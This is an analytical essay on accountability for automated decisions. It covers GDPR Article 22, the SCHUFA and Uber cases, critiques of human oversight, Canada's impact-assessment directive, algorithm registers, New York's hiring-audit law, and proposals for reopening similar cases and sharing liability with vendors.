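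Mills & Reeve advise companies to keep a person available to step in when someone thinks an automated decision was unfair. That is good advice for British firms, but under Article 22 a European firm must first have a contract, a law or explicit consent that allows it to automate the decision, even if it offers human review.

The fine came to almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Gore-Langton describes it as the second-largest penalty under the GDPR. A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to check their systems, but it does very little for the 171 complainants. Divided among them, it would come to about €4.8 million each, but they receive none of it because fines go to the state. It was also imposed at least three and a half years after the last of the events, which made it little help to a driver who could not pay his rent in 2020.

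### Accuracy in the two cases

Neither decision depended on how often the software was wrong. OQ disputed some of SCHUFA's entries, but the Court's reasoning would apply equally to a score based on perfect data. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the Uber decision doesn't include the share of suspended drivers who were innocent, and the authority did not need that figure to find a breach. Uber could not have defended itself by proving that its software identified fraud better than its managers did.

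The SCHUFA ruling gives some support to the view that the right has nothing to do with errors and exists only to give people someone who must answer them. The Court was very concerned that an applicant should be able to get an explanation from whoever had one. Article 22's exceptions also support this view, since they depend on a contract, a law or consent, and an organisation cannot qualify for one by being accurate.

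A rule can aim to prevent errors without requiring anyone to count them. A fire inspector can penalise a hotel for a locked exit even if no guest has been burned. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations that profile people should correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors, and the Court referred to those risks in SCHUFA. A regulator can also establish fairly easily that no person looked at a file, but it can't learn anything from 171 complaints about the thousands of drivers who didn't complain. The two cases therefore show that European law doesn't make the right depend on proof of error, but they don't establish whether lawmakers created it partly to catch errors.

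Castro's complaint about unequal treatment is persuasive here. Under Article 22, Uber could have employed a careless manager who suspended twice as many innocent drivers, provided that he read each file and made up his own mind. Employment or contract law might have helped those drivers, but the right to contest an automated decision would not have. California's hiring exception shows that a regulator can write an accuracy requirement into the rule, and the American law on credit reports shows that a right to have a record checked doesn't have to depend on who made the mistake.

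Errors become relevant in Europe when a driver asks for compensation. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, as well as the breach itself. Suppose Uber's software suspended two drivers for a week and each lost €600. One had been inflating his fares, while the other had taken a detour around a closed road. Uber would have breached Article 22 in both cases. The honest driver can argue that a person who checked the map would have let him go on working, but the other would probably have lost his €600 even if a person had reviewed his case.

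## Accountability for the whole system

Most of these laws require an organisation to show that a suitable person took part in a decision, but not that she improved the results. Green found the same omission in government policy. He collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software. The rest call for officials to use their discretion or play a meaningful part in the decision. None required agencies to test, before adopting a tool, whether their staff could oversee it.

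### Approval before use

Green argues that such rules can make matters worse by reassuring people about tools that nobody should be using. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

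Green concludes that if an agency trusts a tool only because its staff can overrule it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. That goes too far, because the hotline staff in Allegheny County usefully overrode their tool when a fault had distorted its risk scores. Green's argument would be stronger if he asked only for evidence that staff can catch errors when an agency relies on them to do so.

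Green's alternative has two stages. The agency first writes a report to justify the tool. It should rule out some uses altogether, and Green would include facial recognition by the police among them. For other uses, it considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the tool has done in rigorous, open tests. A tool that has done well could decide almost alone where fixed rules settle the answer. A poor tool should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. In between, people should decide without the tool unless research shows that it helps them. The agency would test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and would keep recording overrides after launch.

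In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the tool until the public or an elected body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must report on the technology they want to use, then get the city council's approval after a public meeting.

This process is meant to address errors shared across many cases. It is also meant to make the agency's leaders accountable by requiring them to defend the tool in writing. It can't help a claimant whose file contains somebody else's debt, and it doesn't replace a right of human review, which Green's evidence barely tests.

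The obvious objections are cost and delay. A small town may have nobody who can run experiments. In the hypothetical benefits office, where the software makes half as many errors as the staff, each year of waiting for approval means 5,000 more wrongful refusals. Green would apply the process only to high-stakes decisions, but delay does the most harm in those cases. The office could shorten the wait by running the software alongside its staff without acting on the results, which would also produce some of the evidence Green wants.

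Castro would presumably add that nobody asks existing staff to pass such a test. Green replies that an agency can reject a tool and still reform itself in other ways, which is true, but the agency may not do so.

Public scrutiny may also be weak. Green concedes that robust public participation is an unsolved problem, and a council can approve a long report that few people have read. It can also approve a bad tool because voters like it. Dutch MPs shared the blame for the childcare benefits affair, so a vote by elected politicians does not always prevent a popular injustice.

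### Testing and impact assessment

Canada comes closest to the first of Green's stages. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into production. They must also publish the results and update them when the system changes. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels, with greater duties at higher levels. According to *SCITUS* (2026), the lowest level requires basic transparency and a means of recourse, while the highest requires an independent audit and continuous monitoring. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply.

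The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having a clerk approve each result. Outside experts must review projects at the second level or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Since the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2023, departments must also publish at least a summary of the experts' findings before launch.

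Assessment before launch is the best protection against shared errors because it can catch them before they harm anyone. Testing Robodebt with one invented claimant who worked only from July to December would have exposed the fault in its income averaging. But filling in an assessment form doesn't test the system on any cases. The Government of Canada (2025) describes peer review as a check of the assessment and its supporting documents for technical soundness and ethical problems, so the reviewers may never see the system handle a claim.

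The department that wants an automated system also completes the impact assessment for it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public list of government AI systems, points out that the value of these assessments depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries them out. The officials who left the word "averaging" out of a Cabinet proposal could also have left it out of an assessment form. Publishing the assessment at least puts the department on record, so lawyers and journalists can later compare its answers with the facts.

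*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a person must also make the final decision at the two highest levels. Canada has thus adopted much of Green's first stage while keeping the rule he criticises.

### Public registers

A public register lists the algorithms a government uses, what they do and where to complain. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how much outsiders could learn from one entry in a Dutch city's register. The unnamed city lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry was for Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare and recommends whether someone is eligible, after which a caseworker decides.

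According to the register, the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the register did not include the findings. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. When asked how it measured errors, the city replied that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It was not tracking errors, so it could not know that they were marginal. De Troya and colleagues found no sign that Avola violated anyone's rights, and they thought the city's poor answer was probably due to a lack of expertise or money.

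They also learned that the city passes a complaint to the caseworker handling the case. If no one compares the complaints, a fault in the rules could produce dozens of them without the software's developer hearing of it. The scenario was hypothetical, and the study's eight participants came from the city, an ombudsman's office and campaign groups, with no welfare claimants among them. The study is good evidence of what one entry left out, but not of how often Avola is wrong.

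A register mainly helps when nobody answers for a decision, and even then it only tells people where to start. One of the ombudsman's staff said it gave "the illusion of explanatory power". De Troya and colleagues expect it to be more useful to ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners than to a claimant, and they cite research suggesting that having to fill in a register makes officials review their own systems. That benefit depends on officials listing everything. A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list, published in March, was the longest so far.

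An entry would be much more useful if it included the number of decisions, the reversal rate, the error rate in a random sample and the name of the official in charge. For Avola, the city would first have had to calculate the error rate.

### Independent audit

New York City has the longest record of compulsory audits. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has been responsible for enforcing the law since July 2023.

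Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such software.

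Employers also have a reason not to look for bias. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might give claimants evidence for one.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find. The main figure in each is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the software.

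The ratios are often unreliable because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose another 40 people applied without giving their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 140, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found data missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. On extreme assumptions like this one, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%.

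Some audits had little to do with how an employer used the software. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may use test data when real data are scarce, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the law leaves open whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the software alone would not show whether recruiters add or remove bias afterwards.

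Enforcement was poor too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state's Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller asked for.

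Even with better enforcement, the audits would check for only one kind of shared error, a difference between groups, and would not test accuracy. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would reject many good candidates.

New York's experience is therefore weak evidence against audits in general. An audit would be very different if the auditor could demand files, used a sample the company didn't choose and had to measure wrongful refusals. Gerchick and colleagues recommend some of the easier improvements, such as collecting audits in one public place and keeping permanent copies, since employers now replace old audits with new ones at the same web address.

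### Re-examining refusals nobody contested

The US health department's inspector general had doctors recheck 250 randomly chosen refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers. Regular checks of this kind give an agency an estimate of its error rate. They can also find faults shared across cases, but only if those faults are fairly common.

Suppose a fault in the hypothetical office spoils 1,000 of its 100,000 refusals, or 1%. A random sample of 300 files has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the reviewer recognises only half the errors in the files she reads, the office needs about 600 files for the same chance of finding the fault. At an hour each, that is roughly four months' work for one person, a modest amount of work. But if the fault affects only 50 people, reviewing 600 files has only a 14% chance of finding it. For rare faults, the office must rely mostly on complaints or take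 extra samples from groups with unusual records.

Random checks correct isolated errors only for the few people sampled, and they find nothing if the reviewer relies on the same faulty database as the software.

### From one appeal to every similar case

A duty to reopen similar cases would turn one person's successful appeal into a remedy for everyone with the same problem. Suppose a care worker who earns £900 every four weeks applies for a benefit open to people whose average pay is below £1,200 a month. Her thirteen payments a year come to £11,700, or £975 a month, so she qualifies. But her employer paid her on both the 1st and the 29th of the month she applied, and the software added the two payments, recorded £1,800 and refused her.

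Software wrongly refuses a woman a benefit because she had two paydays in one month. She appeals and sends in her payslips, and a reviewer sees the mistake and grants the benefit. An ordinary right of review would require nothing more, so the software would refuse the next person with two paydays in a month.

Under a duty to reopen, the reviewer must also record why the software was wrong. She writes "four-weekly pay counted twice" and sends the case to the official responsible for the system, who stops all refusals that depend on this calculation. A programmer corrects the code and adds the care worker's file to the tests that every later version must pass. Staff then search the past two years for refused claimants who had two paydays in the month of their application, and find 2,400. The corrected program shows that 1,500 of them qualified and the other 900 earned too much. The office writes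 to the 1,500 and pays what it owes them.

Without this duty, each of them would have had to appeal. If 30% had appealed and the reviewer had caught half the errors, as in the earlier calculations, she would have helped 225 people and left 1,275 without their money.

The search may also turn up wrongful approvals. Someone who earns £1,150 every four weeks averages about £1,246 a month and shouldn't qualify, but in a month with one payday the old program recorded £1,150 and approved them. The office should correct future payments but shouldn't demand the old ones back from people who reported their pay honestly, because the mistake was the office's and those people have probably spent the money.

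An agency that faces a large bill for admitting a fault has a reason to settle a single appeal quietly, as the Australian government tried to do with Ms Masterton. The duty to search for other affected cases should therefore apply whenever a decision changes for a reason that could affect other people, even if the agency concedes before a ruling. Someone outside the agency, such as the tribunal or an ombudsman, should be able to order the search.

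Similar cases are harder to identify when a model has learned from data and has no faulty line of code to correct. The duty to recheck them still works for false records and misapplied rules. If the software confused a woman with a stranger of the same name, for instance, the agency can recheck every match the software made on a name alone. When a prediction proves wrong, that error shows very little about anyone else's case, and the agency would do better to test the model on a large sample.

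### A named official who can stop the system

In the example, the fault caused about 62 people a month to lose money. If an office took another year to stop it, about 750 more people would be wrongly refused. Delays like this are the main argument for naming one official with the power to suspend the system. Robodebt, for example, continued for two and a half years after the tribunal's rulings against it.

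Making a senior official accountable for the whole system is the most direct way to ensure that someone answers for its errors, provided she has real power. If she must ask permission from the manager whose budget depends on the system, she is another moral crumple zone. Green argues that how much blame front-line staff bear should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch the error. The same test is fair for a senior official, who should answer for ignoring a tribunal's ruling but not for a fault that her colleagues hid from her.

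Suspending the software also does harm, because claims pile up while it is off. Usually she only needs to stop the faulty rule, or let the software keep approving claims while staff review the refusals.

Naming a responsible official does little good unless somebody gives that official the information she needs. In the Dutch city, the elected aldermen commission systems like Avola and decide whether to approve them. They are identifiable and have power, but they rely on risk assessments, and the one for Avola contained no error figures.

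### Vendors and users

Most organisations buy or rent this kind of software. New York's law puts every duty on the employer, although the vendor usually trains the model and keeps the data an auditor would need. In the Dutch study, a campaigner asked which body the contractor that built Avola was accountable to, but the register did not include that information.

New and Castro would hold the operator responsible, which is often fair. An employer that sets the cut-off so high that nearly everyone fails can't blame the vendor. But suppose the software misreads dates on CVs and wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants, 50 at each of 40 employers. If each applicant has a claim worth £200, each employer owes £10,000. An employer then has little reason to pay for a £100,000 repair, which it probably couldn't carry out anyway. The vendor could fix the software once for all 40 employers, and would do so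 if it were liable for the whole £400,000.

Shared liability would let the applicant claim from either company and leave the two to divide the cost according to who caused the error. This helps her because she can't be expected to know whether the software or the cut-off was at fault. The law would have to stop vendors from using their contracts to avoid claims by applicants. Otherwise a large vendor could push the whole cost onto small customers.

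Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes New York State bills that would let job applicants and employees sue developers and vendors as well as employers. Compensation through such lawsuits helps with isolated errors as well as shared ones, but a person with a £200 claim will rarely sue alone and needs a group action or a regulator that can order payment.

### Public bodies and private companies

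A public body may refuse a benefit only if the law allows it, usually has to give reasons, and can have its decision overturned in court. A wrongful refusal by a benefits office is therefore a breach of the claimant's legal rights, whatever caused it. Canada's directive is meant to ensure that decisions made with software meet these older legal duties.

A private company has much more freedom. A bank does not have to lend to anyone, so if a programming error makes it refuse a borrower its own policy would have approved, she may have no legal claim. She has a claim if the bank broke a contract, discriminated unlawfully or breached data protection or consumer law. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict still have a case largely because the company promised in its documents that medical staff would decide.

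Competition is supposed to protect borrowers, because a bank that turns away good customers loses them to its rivals. It protects borrowers much less if the rivals use the same credit score, or if nobody discovers that a rejection was a mistake.

Companies have a better case for secrecy than public bodies do. If a lender published its model, competitors could copy it and applicants could learn what to hide. But a regulator or auditor can examine the model in confidence, and a refused borrower can learn which facts counted against her without seeing the formula. For government algorithms, Green would make access to the source code, training data and development process a condition of trust. An agency that can't get this access from a vendor should buy something else, or it will rely on a score that nobody there can examine, as the court did in Loomis's case.

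Whether an organisation is public or private matters less than whether the person can go elsewhere and how much she stands to lose. A Medicare Advantage insurer is a private company, but it administers a public programme, and a patient who needs rehabilitation this week can't shop around. The insurer should therefore have nearly the same duties as a public body. A shop that uses software to decide who gets a discount voucher should have very few.

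No single author proposes everything in the following table, which combines the main proposals into a minimum for high-stakes decisions.

| | Public body | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Published tests and impact assessment, with outside review | Tests and assessment that a regulator can inspect |
| Public information | Register entry with error figures | Notice to applicants; audits in a public collection |
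| During use | Random re-examination of refusals | Independent audit, with access to the vendor's data |
| After a proven error | Reopen all similar cases and pay arrears | Correct the records, reconsider everyone affected, compensate where the law provides |
| Who answers | Named official, subject to the courts | Named executive, with liability shared by the vendor |

Green disagrees with New and Castro most about timing. Green wants agencies to get public approval before they use a high-stakes tool. New and Castro would let operators use one without prior approval and leave any penalty to a regulator afterwards. Their approach avoids delay and suits a lender, which can compensate borrowers later. It suits a benefits office less well, because a family may have lost its home by the time a regulator acts.

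When evidence is limited, Green would keep people in charge until research shows that a tool improves their decisions. Coglianese and Huq care more about which process performs better, so they would be more willing to replace officials with poor records. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at the highest levels of impact, without a comparison of error rates.
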